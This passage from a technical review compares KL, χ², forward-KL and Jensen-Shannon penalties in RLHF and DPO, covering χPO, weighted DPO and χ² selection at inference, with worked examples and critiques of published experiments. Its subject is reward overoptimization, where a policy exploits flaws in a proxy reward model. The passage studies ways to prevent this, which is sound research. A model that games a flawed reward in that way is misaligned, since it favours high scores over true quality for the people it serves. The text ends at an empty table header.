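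Larger policies narrowed the gap between online and offline training only slowly, and better classification did not explain the online advantage. Offline policies learned to identify the preferred response in 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs, while online policies stayed at or below about 50% and still wrote better responses. When Tang and colleagues switched to imitating the winner of each pair, the online advantage remained on most tasks, but training on the shuffled data now worked about as well as online training. The importance of timing therefore seems to depend on the loss.

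Some of the gap may also be specific to IPO, because training online changes its objective. Offline IPO's optimal policy tilts toward responses that beat those of the policy that generated the dataset. Calandriello and colleagues proved that online IPO's optimal policy tilts toward responses that beat its own, which makes it an equilibrium of a two-player game. The two methods would therefore produce different policies even with perfect training. DPO differs because, under the Bradley-Terry model, the standard RLHF solution is a stationary point of both its online and offline forms. Online training should not always perform better, either. According to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, RLHF, DPO and online DPO can each outperform the others, depending on which preferences the reward model and policy cannot represent.

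### A penalty that works only near the reference

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) offers an explanation that also covers DPO. When h is small, the DPO loss is approximately a constant, minus a term proportional to h, plus a term proportional to h². The h² term acts as the KL penalty. If both responses are sampled from the current policy, the gradient of the average h² is proportional to the gradient of the KL, which is also why the k2 estimator gives the right gradient. If they are sampled from the reference policy, the two gradients agree only while the policies are close.

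Suppose tuning raises one response's probability from one in 10,000 to one half and scales down all the others by the same factor. The KL is then 3.9 nats. The average of h²/4 matches the KL for small changes, but here it is only 0.004 on pairs sampled from the reference policy, because the favored response almost never appears in them.

Their remedy weights each pair by the product of its two density ratios, with a cap to stop a few pairs from dominating. The weighted average approximates training on the current policy's responses without generating any. They tested it on TL;DR with Llama 3.2 3B, using two passes through the data and a gold reward model as judge. At λ = 0.01, DPO and most of its existing corrections peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. χPO, which adds a χ² penalty, was an exception. Weighted DPO did not decline, and its KL leveled off at about 30 nats.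 At λ = 0.1, it used more KL than the other methods and achieved a higher win rate.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of this to an effect like early stopping. As training makes the dataset's responses less likely, their weights shrink and the updates approach zero. That would put the policy at a better point on DPO's curve without changing the curve. With GPT-4 as judge, the weighted method also had a higher win rate than DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data (74.0% against 71.1%), but the two were compared at equal λ, not equal KL. Comparing it with DPO checkpoints at the same KL would show whether the method improves the curve or only stops at a better point on it.

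Song and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, keep the offline preference pairs but measure the KL penalty on fresh, unlabeled responses from the current policy. Their method, HyPO, outperformed DPO. They attribute the advantage of online methods to coverage, meaning how well the data represents the responses a tuned policy produces. This seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' replay experiment, where shuffled online data had the same coverage as the online run but much worse results. The two findings are compatible if the data has to cover what the policy produces at each point in training. A shuffled dataset contains the responses that the policy will eventually favor, but few of them appear when the penalty is needed to restrain the policy.

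## How another divergence changes the best policy

The exponential tilt is the best policy only when the penalty is a KL divergence. A different penalty gives a different best policy, even with the same proxy reward and reference policy. Most proposed replacements come from the f-divergences, a family that includes the KL in both directions. The best policies under these penalties also have formulas, so we can compare the penalties before training.

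### From the penalty to the density ratio

Write w for the density ratio π(y | x)/π₀(y | x) of a response. An f-divergence averages a convex function of w over the reference policy's responses:

D_f(π ‖ π₀) = E₀[f(w)], with f(1) = 0.

Setting f(w) = w log w gives the usual KL. The best policy maximizes E₀[w · r − λf(w)], subject to E₀[w] = 1 so that the probabilities add up to one. A Lagrange multiplier μ takes care of this condition and splits the problem into one small problem per response, which is to maximize w · r − λf(w) − μw. Setting the derivative to zero gives

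f′(w) = (r − μ)/λ.

Since f is convex, f′ rises with w, so a response with a higher proxy reward gets a higher density ratio under every penalty in the table below. If (r − μ)/λ is below f′(0), the equation has no solution and the best policy gives the response zero probability.

| Penalty | f(w) | Best density ratio | Rise in log w per unit of r/λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | w log w | proportional to e^(r/λ) | 1 |
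| χ² | ½(w − 1)² | 1 + (r − μ)/λ, or 0 if that is negative | 1/w |
| Forward KL | −log w | λ/(μ − r) | w |
| Jensen-Shannon | w log w − (w + 1) log((w + 1)/2) | 1/(2e^((μ − r)/λ) − 1) | 1 + w |

*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) derives the general solution this way. It also gives a simpler formula that applies the inverse of f′ to r/λ and then rescales the results to sum to one, but it is correct only for the KL. For the other penalties, μ has to stay inside the inverse of f′.

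The last column, which equals 1/(w · f″(w)), shows how the penalties differ at the top of the proxy's ranking. Under the KL, each extra unit of r/λ multiplies the density ratio by e. Under χ², it adds a fixed amount to the ratio, so the relative increase shrinks as the ratio grows. Under the forward KL and Jensen-Shannon penalties, the relative increase grows with the ratio. The forward KL is infinite if the tuned policy drops a response completely, but it rises slowly when a rare response becomes common.

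### Proxy reward and true quality at the same KL

No other penalty can achieve higher proxy reward than the KL penalty at the same KL, because the KL penalty's optimal policies, the exponential tilts, form the proxy frontier. This advantage comes from measuring divergence by KL. If we measure it by χ² instead, the χ² policies have the highest proxy reward at each level of divergence.

In the three-response example, the average proxy reward before tuning is 0.11. A χ² penalty with λ = 1/3 gives density ratios of 1 + 3(r − 0.11), which are 0.67 for plain, 3.67 for good and 6.67 for flashy. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities gives tuned probabilities of 0.603, 0.330 and 0.067. The average proxy reward is then 0.330 + 2 × 0.067 = 0.464, the average true value is 0.330 − 0.067 = 0.264, and the KL is about 0.31 nats. The next table sets λ for each of the other penalties to give the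 same KL.

| Penalty | λ | Ratio, plain | Ratio, good | Ratio, flashy | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ² | 0.33 | 0.67 | 3.67 | 6.67 | 0.464 | 0.264 |
| KL | 0.72 | 0.70 | 2.82 | 11.30 | 0.480 | 0.141 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 2.60 | 0.77 | 1.76 | 15.02 | 0.459 | 0.008 |
| Forward KL | 1.66 | 0.79 | 1.50 | 15.61 | 0.447 | −0.021 |

The χ² policy has 3% less proxy reward than the tilt but nearly twice the true value, because it gives the flashy response much less often. Its true value is higher only if the flashy response is worth less than about 1.65, compared with the proxy's score of 2. If the response were worth 2, true value would equal proxy reward and the tilt would do better. If it were worth 5, the order of the whole table would reverse, with the forward KL at 0.92, Jensen-Shannon at 0.91, the KL at 0.82 and χ² at 0.66.

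As λ approaches zero, all four policies still move all their probability to the response with the highest proxy reward, giving a KL of 4.61 nats and a true value of −1 in this example. The χ² policy reaches this endpoint at λ = 0.01, while the tilt only approaches it. A different penalty can therefore change only the policies between the untuned policy and this endpoint.

Changing the divergence doesn't always change the set of best policies. Suppose the proxy gives only two scores, as a pass-or-fail checker does. On a single prompt, the best policy then has one density ratio for all passing responses and another for all failing ones, and the two must average to one. That leaves only one number to choose, so every f-divergence produces the same set of policies, but at different values of λ. A KL budget could still be split differently between prompts under different penalties, but on any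 one prompt the choice of divergence can affect the curve only if the proxy gives at least three different scores.

### How far a reward model's accuracy carries over

The theoretical case for χ² is that it measures how much a reward model's error can grow when the policy changes. Let e be the proxy's error on a response and ε² its average square on the reference policy's responses, which is roughly what reward-model training makes small. The average size of the error under a tuned policy is E₀[w · |e|], and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

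E_π[|e|] ≤ ε · √C, where C = E₀[w²].

C is the coverage coefficient, and a larger value means that the reference policy's samples represent the tuned policy less well. It is 1 for the reference policy and 1/p for a policy that always gives the same response, where p is the probability of that response under the reference policy. C equals one plus twice the χ² divergence, so limiting χ² directly limits how much the error can grow. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, base their argument for χ² on this inequality.

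A small KL gives no such guarantee. Suppose tuning raises one response's probability from one in a million to 1% and scales down the rest. The KL is only 0.08 nats, but C is about 101, so the error can grow tenfold, and it does if the proxy is wrong only about that response.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) also arrives at χ², but assumes only that proxy and true reward have a positive correlation ρ under the reference policy. It proves that a χ²-based penalty then gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The follow-up paper *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the strength of that penalty as σ_p√(1 − ρ²), where σ_p is the proxy's standard deviation.

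For single responses the argument is short. The part of the proxy that true quality doesn't explain has a standard deviation of σ_p√(1 − ρ²). By Cauchy-Schwarz again, tuning can raise the average of that part by at most σ_p√(1 − ρ²) · √(C − 1). Any further gain in proxy reward has to come from true quality, whose standard deviation is σ_v, so

gain in true quality ≥ (σ_v/(ρσ_p)) · [gain in proxy reward − σ_p√(1 − ρ²) · √(C − 1)].

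In the three-response example, ρ is 0.58. The inequality guarantees a gain of at least 0.10 for the χ² policy in the table, which actually gains 0.18, and at least 0.05 for the tilt, which actually gains 0.06. Laidlaw and colleagues prove their version for agents that take many actions in a row, so they measure χ² between the distributions of situations and actions that two policies produce, rather than actions alone.

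Correlation also explains where the χ² policy's true quality peaks in the example. As long as every response has a nonzero probability, the density ratio is linear in the proxy reward, and the change in true quality equals the covariance of proxy reward and true quality under the reference policy, divided by λ. If that covariance is positive, true quality rises as λ falls. In the example it reaches 0.64 at λ = 0.11, where the KL is 2.33 nats. The plain response's probability is then zero, and lowering λ further moves probability from the good response to the flashy one. The tilt's true quality peaks at 0.14, where the KL is only 0.21 nats.

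### Caps on the density ratio

The two penalties also put different limits on how much the policy can boost a single response. Let R be the range of the proxy reward. Under χ², μ is never below the average proxy reward, so the density ratio cannot exceed 1 + R/λ. Under KL, the limit is exp(R/λ). With R = 1 and λ = 0.1, the limit is 11 under χ² and about 22,000 under KL.

Comparing the two penalties at the same λ exaggerates their difference, since λ means something different for each. But at any λ, doubling a response's lead over μ doubles its added boost under χ², whereas it squares the boost under the KL.

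The cap greatly reduces the number of draws needed to sample from the χ² policy. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to do this sampling without any training. The method draws responses from the reference policy and uses them to estimate μ. It then draws a fresh set and accepts each response with a probability proportional to its density ratio. This takes on the order of R/λ draws, up to a logarithmic factor. Applying the same procedure to a tilt could take a number of draws that grows exponentially with R/λ.

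### A bound on the loss in true quality

These pieces combine into a guarantee. Let π* be any policy worth competing with and C* its coverage coefficient. Let π̂ be the policy that maximizes proxy reward minus the χ² penalty, which is λC/2 apart from a constant, and let Ĉ be its coverage coefficient. The true quality of π̂ can fall short of that of π* for three reasons. The proxy may underrate π* by up to ε√C*. The penalty may hold π̂ back, which costs at most λC*/2 − λĈ/2 in proxy reward. And the proxy may overrate π̂ by up to ε√Ĉ. Adding these up gives

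loss ≤ ε√C* + λC*/2 + (ε√Ĉ − λĈ/2).

The expression in parentheses is at most ε²/(2λ), however far π̂ has moved from the reference policy, because the penalty grows faster than the possible error. This step fails with a KL penalty, since Ĉ can grow exponentially with the KL. Setting λ = ε/√C* makes the whole bound 2ε√C*. With a typical proxy error of 0.01 and a comparison policy with C* = 4, the loss is at most 0.04.

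Little improvement on this is possible. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that for any method that relies on the reward model, and any coverage level C* of at least 16 that a policy can reach, there is a problem on which the method loses at least ε√C*/4. They also show that best-of-n can do worse. Even with the ideal n, its loss on some problems scales with ε^(2/3), which is much larger than ε when ε is small.

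The guarantee is that some λ makes the policy nearly as good as any policy that the reference policy's samples cover well, which theorists call a single-policy guarantee. Comparable results for DPO and other methods without such a penalty depend on the worst-covered policy the model could represent, so they guarantee very little for a language model. The single-policy guarantee still allows overoptimization. Its ε²/(2λ) term grows without limit as λ approaches zero, consistent with the χ² policy ending at the same top-scoring response as the tilt.

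### The link function in χPO

DPO's derivation also works for many other penalties. When f′(w) = (r − μ)/λ, the reward is λf′(w) + μ, and μ cancels as Z(x) does in DPO. Wang and colleagues prove that this works if f′ is invertible and undefined at w = 0. The KL, the forward KL and Jensen-Shannon all meet these conditions.

Pure χ² does not. It can push a response's probability all the way to zero, and every reward below a certain level then leads to the same zero, so the policy no longer reveals the reward. Huang, Zhan and colleagues solve this by adding the two penalties together:

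f(w) = ½(w − 1)² + w log w, which gives f′(w) = w + log w.

As w approaches zero, the logarithm goes to minus infinity, so no response ever disappears. Their algorithm, χPO, is DPO with log w replaced by φ(w) = w + log w:

−log σ(λφ(w_w) − λφ(w_l)),

where w_w and w_l are the density ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. The full version also clips the difference inside σ to plus or minus twice the reward range. The weight on the logarithm makes no difference to the guarantee as long as it is positive.

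When the density ratio w is small, φ behaves like DPO's logarithm, but the w term dominates as the ratio grows. Raising the ratio from 10 to 100 takes an extra 2.3λ of implicit reward under DPO and 92λ under χPO.

### An example with four responses

Huang, Zhan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a prompt that has four possible responses and a dataset of n comparisons. For n = 100, the reference policy gives a safe response 50% of the time, a filler response 49% of the time, and each of two rare responses 0.5% of the time. The safe response is worth 0.5 and the filler response is worth 0. One of the rare responses is worth 1 and the other 0, and the reward model has to learn from the data which is which.

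There is a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the 100 pairs. The data then fits both possibilities equally well, and the reward model may give the worthless response a score of 1. No method can reliably find the best response from such data, but a good method should at least stay close to the safe response's 0.5.

The table shows the best policies for this mistaken reward model under each penalty. The untuned policy's true value is 0.255.

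| Penalty | Worthless rare response at λ = 0.1 | True value at λ = 0.1 | Best true value at any λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, as in DPO | 60% | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| χ² plus KL, as in χPO | 3% | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| χ² | 3% | 0.48 | 0.49 |

At λ = 0.1 the KL policy is worse than the untuned one. It also makes every response in the dataset less likely, including the safe one, which drops from 50% to 40%. Under the mixed penalty the safe response rises to 93%. Huang, Zhan and colleagues point out that the drop under KL may help explain why DPO often lowers the probability of preferred responses.

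Huang, Zhan and colleagues introduce the example as one in which no λ lets DPO match χPO. But the failure they calculate for these four responses applies only when λ is at most 1/(2 log n), which is 0.11 here. A larger λ works fairly well. At λ = 1/log n, the KL policy falls short of the safe response by only about 1/√n, the same rate the theory guarantees for χPO, and its true value is 0.49 with 10,000 comparisons. χPO does better than its guarantee in this example and is much less sensitive to λ. They need a more complicated construction, given in an appendix, to rule out every λ for DPO.

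### What the guarantee assumes

The formal guarantee for χPO requires that the reference policy generated both responses in every pair and that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The language model must also be able to represent the best policy under the mixed penalty, its implicit rewards must stay within a known range, and training must find the policy that fits the data best. Real preference datasets often break the first requirement because they include responses from other models.

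The bound is also far too large to predict a model's quality, because it contains a factor of e^(2R), where R is the range of the true reward. For a range of 5, this factor is about 22,000. It comes from the Bradley-Terry model, in which comparisons give little information about how much better a response is when it nearly always wins. The bound is still useful for comparing how methods scale with coverage.

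λ is also hard to choose because the ideal value depends on the coverage of the policy one hopes to match, which nobody knows in advance. A default based only on the amount of data and the size of the model class still gives a guarantee, but its bound grows with C* instead of √C*.

The guarantee fails if preferences don't follow a single scale of quality, as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The goal then becomes to find a policy that no other policy beats on average. Huang, Zhan and colleagues construct two such problems that no algorithm can tell apart, however many comparisons it has. Any algorithm misses that goal by a fixed amount on at least one of them, even though the data covers a winning policy well.

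### Newer theory for the whole family

*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how many labeled samples each penalty requires for learning from a fixed dataset. With a KL penalty, the number grows with the coverage coefficient of the best policy, but it does not depend on coverage with χ² or any other penalty whose f curves upward at least as fast as some fixed parabola.

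Zhao and colleagues judge each method on its own objective, penalty included, so their result is weaker than it sounds. A strong χ² penalty keeps the best policy so close to the reference policy that errors elsewhere hardly matter. The best policy may therefore be easy to learn without being very good.

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to online training, in which people compare fresh responses from the current policy. It covers every f-divergence that meets Wang and colleagues' condition. For all of these, the total shortfall of one of its algorithms over T rounds grows only like log T. The divergence affects a constant factor, which is the largest value of the quantity in the last column of the first table above. This factor is 1 for the KL, less than 1 for the mixture of χ² and KL, and at least 1 for the forward KL. A small value means an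 error in the estimated reward has little effect on the policy. The paper's simulations with ten possible responses agree with this ordering for the KL and the mixture.

These shortfalls also include the penalty, and the analysis assumes that the reward model can represent true quality exactly and keeps receiving labels to correct it. The analysis therefore provides little evidence about a fixed, flawed proxy, which is what makes true quality rise and then fall.

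Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, find a similar theoretical benefit in a version of DPO that also uses ratings of how much better one response is than the other. With a χ² term added, their bound depends on the best policy's coverage instead of the worst policy's. But they found that the term could make training numerically unstable in practice.

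All these formulas describe policies that training may not reach. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove this for a basic form of reinforcement learning in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. In their example, the starting policy gives the best response at least one time in six. Training can still make that response extremely rare while the average reward keeps rising, and then take exponentially many steps to recover it. This happens even with a perfect reward, exact gradients and a KL penalty toward the starting policy. Repeatedly resetting the reference policy to the current one avoids the problem and allows a strong penalty at each stage without tying the final policy to the starting point.

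## Experiments that replace KL with another divergence

In theory, a χ² penalty can give better or worse true quality than the exponential tilt at the same KL, depending on how good the highest-scoring responses really are. An experimenter could find out which is typical by plotting true quality against KL for each penalty, using enough values of λ to locate both peaks. Most published comparisons instead use the same λ for both penalties, which does not give them the same KL, or use the best λ for each.

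### χPO against DPO

Huang, Zhan and colleagues trained Pythia-1B on about 93,000 pairs of TL;DR summaries, using either DPO or their own χPO, which adds a χ² term to the KL penalty. GPT-4o compared the trained models' summaries with the dataset's summaries on 512 posts. The table gives win rates at the end of training, with standard errors over three random seeds.

| λ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
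|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

In the first row, a standard setup for DPO, the two methods differ by 0.7 points, with a standard error of about 2.5. DPO gets much worse with longer training, and at the weaker penalty it almost never wins, while χPO stays above 50%. χPO is clearly more robust to poor settings. The paper says this holds over two orders of magnitude of λ, but the two values in the table differ by only a factor of ten.

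The table provides little evidence that χPO has a higher peak. χPO's best result is 56.5 and DPO's is 55.8, and the table may miss DPO's true peak because every entry comes from the end of a run. In a two-pass run with evaluations every 250 steps, DPO peaked about halfway through the first pass and then declined, while χPO improved smoothly and leveled off during the second pass.

At the same λ, χPO also had a much lower KL than DPO. Huang, Zhan and colleagues take this as a sign of a better trade-off, but a larger λ would also lower DPO's KL. They plot win rate and KL separately against training steps, so their results don't show which method has the higher win rate at a given KL. They also sampled at temperature 0 for the win rates and at temperature 1 for the KL, so the two measurements describe slightly different policies.

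χPO had more tuning than DPO as well. Large density ratios sometimes made training unstable, so the team replaced χPO's function w + log w with

w^a + γ log w,

where w is the density ratio, and tried a = 1/4 or 1 and γ = 0.1 or 1 at each λ. Five of the six χPO entries in the table use a = 1/4, which corresponds to a divergence between KL and χ². If the team chose among the four combinations using the same win rates, luck alone could have added a point or two to χPO's results.

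The version with a = 1/4 and γ = 0.1, used in four of the entries, restrains moderate changes to the policy less than DPO does, and extreme changes more. Under DPO, a response's implicit reward rises by λ for each unit of log w. Under this version it rises by λ(0.25w^(1/4) + 0.1), which is less than λ until w reaches about 168.

Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, provide independent support for χPO's robustness at a weak penalty.

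### Why χ² tolerates a poor choice of λ

The caps on the density ratio explain much of this robustness. A policy's KL cannot exceed the logarithm of its largest density ratio. If proxy rewards have range R, the best policy's KL is at most log(1 + R/λ) with a χ² penalty and R/λ with a KL penalty.

With R = 1, reducing λ from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the limit on KL from 3.0 to 5.3 nats under the χ² penalty and from 20 to 200 nats under the KL penalty. A limit of 200 nats is too high to offer any protection. The policy's actual KL may be far below either limit, but a tenfold error in λ can raise the χ² limit by at most 2.3 nats.

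This helps a developer who can do only a few training runs, because it makes a good stopping point easier to find, but it may not improve quality at that point. A controller that adjusts an ordinary KL penalty to reach a target KL would offer a similar benefit.

### Accuracy and diversity under other penalties

KL-penalized training tends to make a model's answers more alike, so Wang and colleagues tested whether another penalty would preserve more variety. They trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data with f-DPO, their generalization of DPO, and sampled 25 responses to each test prompt. They compared KL, forward KL, Jensen-Shannon and three α-divergences, a family that runs from KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1.

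The first three columns of figures in the table are their results at temperature 1. Entropy measures how unpredictable the responses are, and the column after it gives the share of two-word sequences that are distinct. The last column is not from their paper and is explained below.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Distinct two-word sequences | Cut needed at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.151 | 22,000-fold |
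| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.159 | 44,000-fold |
| α = 0.3 | 59.8% | 12.85 | 0.199 | 102-fold |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.206 | 36-fold |
| α = 0.7 | 57.4% | 12.98 | 0.202 | 20-fold |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.210 | 11-fold |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice of penalty involves a tradeoff between accuracy and diversity. However, their accuracy is apparently the share of held-out pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly, which had almost no relation to win rate in Rafailov and colleagues' DPO runs. All six accuracies are also multiples of 1/256, which suggests that the test set had 256 pairs. If so, the standard error is about three percentage points, and KL ranked only one more pair correctly than Jensen-Shannon.

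Some of the policies may have barely moved, which could also explain the diversity results. In f-DPO, a response's implicit reward is λf′(w) plus a constant. Suppose the preferred response keeps its original probability, so its w is 1. The last column shows how far the rejected response's probability must fall before the preferred one leads by one point. Under KL, the rejected response's w must satisfy −log w = 10, a 22,000-fold cut, while under forward KL it must satisfy 1/w − 1 = 10, only an 11-fold cut.

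The penalties that need smaller cuts also have higher entropy, apart from the close pair of KL and Jensen-Shannon. So the forward KL policy may have kept more of the reference policy's variety because it had changed less. A larger λ under the ordinary KL penalty might have had the same effect.

At equal KL, a forward KL penalty can give less diversity than a KL penalty. The earlier example with plain, good and flashy responses compared four penalties at a KL of 0.31 nats. Entropy was 0.88 nats under KL, 0.85 under χ², 0.83 under Jensen-Shannon and 0.80 under forward KL. Three responses cannot represent a language model, and tuning raises entropy in this example because the reference policy nearly always gives the plain response.

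In another experiment, Wang and colleagues tuned GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews and plotted reward against divergence. For each penalty, f-DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at the same divergence. The experiment compares training methods rather than penalties. It also involves no overoptimization, because PPO trained on the same sentiment classifier that scored the results.

PPO was unstable when the team subtracted a forward KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty from the reward. They attribute this to the penalty's larger range of values, which made it hard for PPO's value network to predict the reward. Their formula suggests another problem, because it averages f(w) over the tuned policy's responses, whereas an f-divergence averages it over the reference policy's. For forward KL, f(w) is −log w, so subtracting λf(w) adds λ log w to the reward, which rewards the policy for moving away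 from the reference. If the code followed the formula, instability would be expected. Putting the penalty in a separate loss worked better.

Wang and colleagues also examined calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. They proved that the calibration error can rise by at most the average of 2√(2 · KL). Since this error cannot exceed 1, the bound is uninformative when KL is above about 0.125 nats. In their experiments, calibration worsened during training under every penalty, but it worsened less with a larger λ.

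### Changing the distance to the target

Two methods with similar names use the divergence for a different purpose. In f-DPG (Go et al., 2023), the experimenter specifies a target distribution and then trains the policy to minimize an f-divergence from it. f-PO (Han, Jiang et al., 2025) does something similar with preference pairs. Its target is the ordinary exponential tilt, so the penalty on distance from the reference policy is still KL.

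With a perfect model and perfect training, every choice of f leads to the same target. A language model can only approximate that target, so the choice of divergence affects which errors it makes. Minimizing the KL from the policy to the target favors concentrating on some of the target's likely responses, while minimizing the KL from the target to the policy favors covering all of them.

For one labeled pair, let q = σ(λh), where h is the DPO margin. This is the probability the policy's implicit rewards give to the labeled preference. The f-PO loss is

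(1 − ε) · f(q/(1 − ε)) + ε · f((1 − q)/ε),

where ε is a small number that softens the label. Choosing f(u) = −log u and letting ε approach zero gives DPO. Choosing u log u gives an existing method called EXO. For a pair with a single label, the loss is lowest at q = 1 − ε whatever the choice of f. With ε = 0.01, this puts λh at 4.6.

When labelers disagree, the choice of f changes where the loss is minimized. If 73% of labelers prefer the first response, the minimum is at λh = 0.97 for the DPO form and 2.11 for the EXO form. The EXO form therefore moves the policy further on disputed pairs, so even these two losses can lead to different KLs at the same λ.

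Han and colleagues got their best results with an α-divergence. On AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark with an AI judge, their tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct had a length-adjusted win rate of up to 45.3%. These results are evidence about how to approach the tilt, but not about whether a penalty other than KL would give a better target.

### Choosing responses with χ² at inference

Huang, Block and colleagues tested χ² without training a policy, using the sampling method described earlier. Suppose four responses have proxy rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6. Best-of-4 would always return the response with the highest reward. The sampling method finds the μ for which the average of max(0, (r − μ)/λ) is 1, where r is a response's proxy reward, then picks a response at random with these values as weights. With λ = 1, μ is 2.5, so the method returns the top response 87.5% of the time and the second-best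 12.5%. With λ = 4, μ is −1, and it returns the top response only 44% of the time.

They generated about 20,000 responses per prompt and used four reward models of 1.4 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were school and competition mathematics and college-level multiple-choice questions, so they could measure true quality by checking answers. The table shows the relative change in accuracy for Mistral-7B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Both methods could use up to 8,192 samples.

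| Reward model | χ² selection, best λ | Best-of-8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, 1.4 billion | +4% | −12% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +25% | +22% |
| Llama, 3 billion | +57% | +58% |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion | +53% | +64% |

The paper's tables cover 44 combinations of task, language model and reward model. χ² selection was more accurate than best-of-n in 28 of them, less accurate in 15 and tied in one. It was more accurate in 20 of the 22 comparisons that used the two smallest reward models, but in only 8 of the 22 that used the two largest. Many of the differences are small compared with their standard errors.

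This pattern fits the theory that χ² helps when high proxy scores are misleading. On one mathematics problem that Huang, Block and colleagues examined, ArmoRM gave its highest score to a correct answer, so best-of-n would always be right with enough samples. χ² selection would sometimes return a lower-scoring response, with no benefit.

The comparison also favored χ² selection because it used the best λ for that method but fixed best-of-n at 8,192 samples, a KL of about 8 nats by the standard formula. When the researchers tuned n, the two methods performed similarly. They attribute this to answers being either right or wrong, a case where their theory predicts that best-of-n does well. They expect a larger difference on finer measures, such as whether a whole proof is correct. A test on 128 instructions with GPT-4o-mini as judge was too noisy to distinguish the methods.

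At a fixed λ, the accuracy of χ² selection generally did not fall as the number of samples grew, whereas the accuracy of best-of-n often rose and then fell. This is largely because χ² selection approaches one fixed policy with more samples, so its accuracy has to level off. Sampling from an exponential tilt with a fixed λ would also approach a fixed policy. Best-of-n has no setting other than n, so it optimizes harder with each additional sample.

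The experiment therefore compares a χ² penalty with no penalty, rather than with a KL penalty. Huang, Block and colleagues did not test an exponential tilt, but anyone with their 20,000 scored responses per prompt could reweight them by both formulas and compare accuracy at equal KL without generating new text.

### χ² and KL penalties in reinforcement learning

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties by training language models with PPO against a small reward model and measuring true quality with a larger one. They tried a range of λ for each penalty, with five random seeds per setting. The table gives the median gold reward and the standard deviation over seeds at each penalty's best λ.

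| Policy | Gold reward |
|---|---|
| Before tuning | 16.37 |
| Tuned without a penalty | 9.16 ± 0.80 |
| Tuned with a KL penalty | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| Tuned with a χ² penalty | 16.94 ± 0.07 |

Adding a penalty made a large difference, but the choice between χ² and KL did not. The χ² policies gained 0.57 over the untuned model and the KL policies gained 0.44. The 0.13 gap is about half the standard deviation of the KL runs, too small to establish a difference with five seeds. The χ² results varied less across seeds, and χ², like χPO, worked well over a wider range of λ.

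Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to comparing two peaks, because λ could be chosen separately for each penalty. It still doesn't compare them at equal KL, and a developer who has only the proxy can't choose λ by gold reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that a policy could exploit the gold model with enough optimization, so they did not report a policy trained on it.

Strictly, their penalty is the square root of the χ² divergence. The square root changes which λ leads to which policy, but not the set of best policies, because a policy that maximizes reward minus the penalty still has the highest reward of any policy with the same χ² divergence.

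They also ran four control tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a small gridworld. Actions in these tasks affect later situations, so the penalty can apply to actions, to the situations the policy reaches, or to combinations of the two. With penalties on actions alone, KL gave higher true reward than χ² in three of the four tasks. With penalties on combinations of situations and actions, χ² was better in all four. With penalties on situations alone, each was better in two.

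In the insulin task, the true reward depended much more on what the penalty measured than on which divergence it used. With χ², penalizing combinations of situations and actions instead of actions alone improved the true reward from −74,800 to −47,600. KL scored almost the same, −48,900, when applied to the same combinations. The χ² penalty on actions alone did slightly worse than the untuned policy, which scored −72,600.

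Penalizing actions is equivalent to penalizing situations and actions together for a chatbot that gives a single response to each prompt. The two can differ for an agent that uses tools, because a small change in one action may lead to very different situations later.

### Forward KL with pass-or-fail rewards

Many developers who use GRPO put the k3 estimator in the loss, so they have trained with something close to a forward KL penalty, perhaps without intending to. The earlier experiments with k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss therefore indirectly compare the two directions. Shah and colleagues' results favor the usual reverse KL, but Yao and colleagues' results favor the forward KL, so the outcome may depend more on the algorithm than on the direction of the KL.

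With a pass-or-fail checker, both penalties have the same set of best policies on any one prompt, so much of any difference between their results must come from the training process or the choice of λ.

This also affects how much a new divergence can increase diversity. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem by one correct method 9% of the time and by another 1% of the time. If tuning raises its total accuracy to 90%, the best policy under any f-divergence uses the first method 81% of the time and the second 9%. The chance of seeing the second method at least once in 16 attempts rises from 15% to 78%.

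The best policy under the KL-penalized objective would keep the second method. If a trained model loses that method altogether, the cause must be training that falls short of the best policy, not the objective itself. Forward KL may still help in practice, since it heavily penalizes dropping a response that the reference policy gives. An experiment on this should compare models at the same accuracy and report how many different correct solutions each one finds.

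### The evidence side by side

| Design | KL matched? | Outcome measure | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
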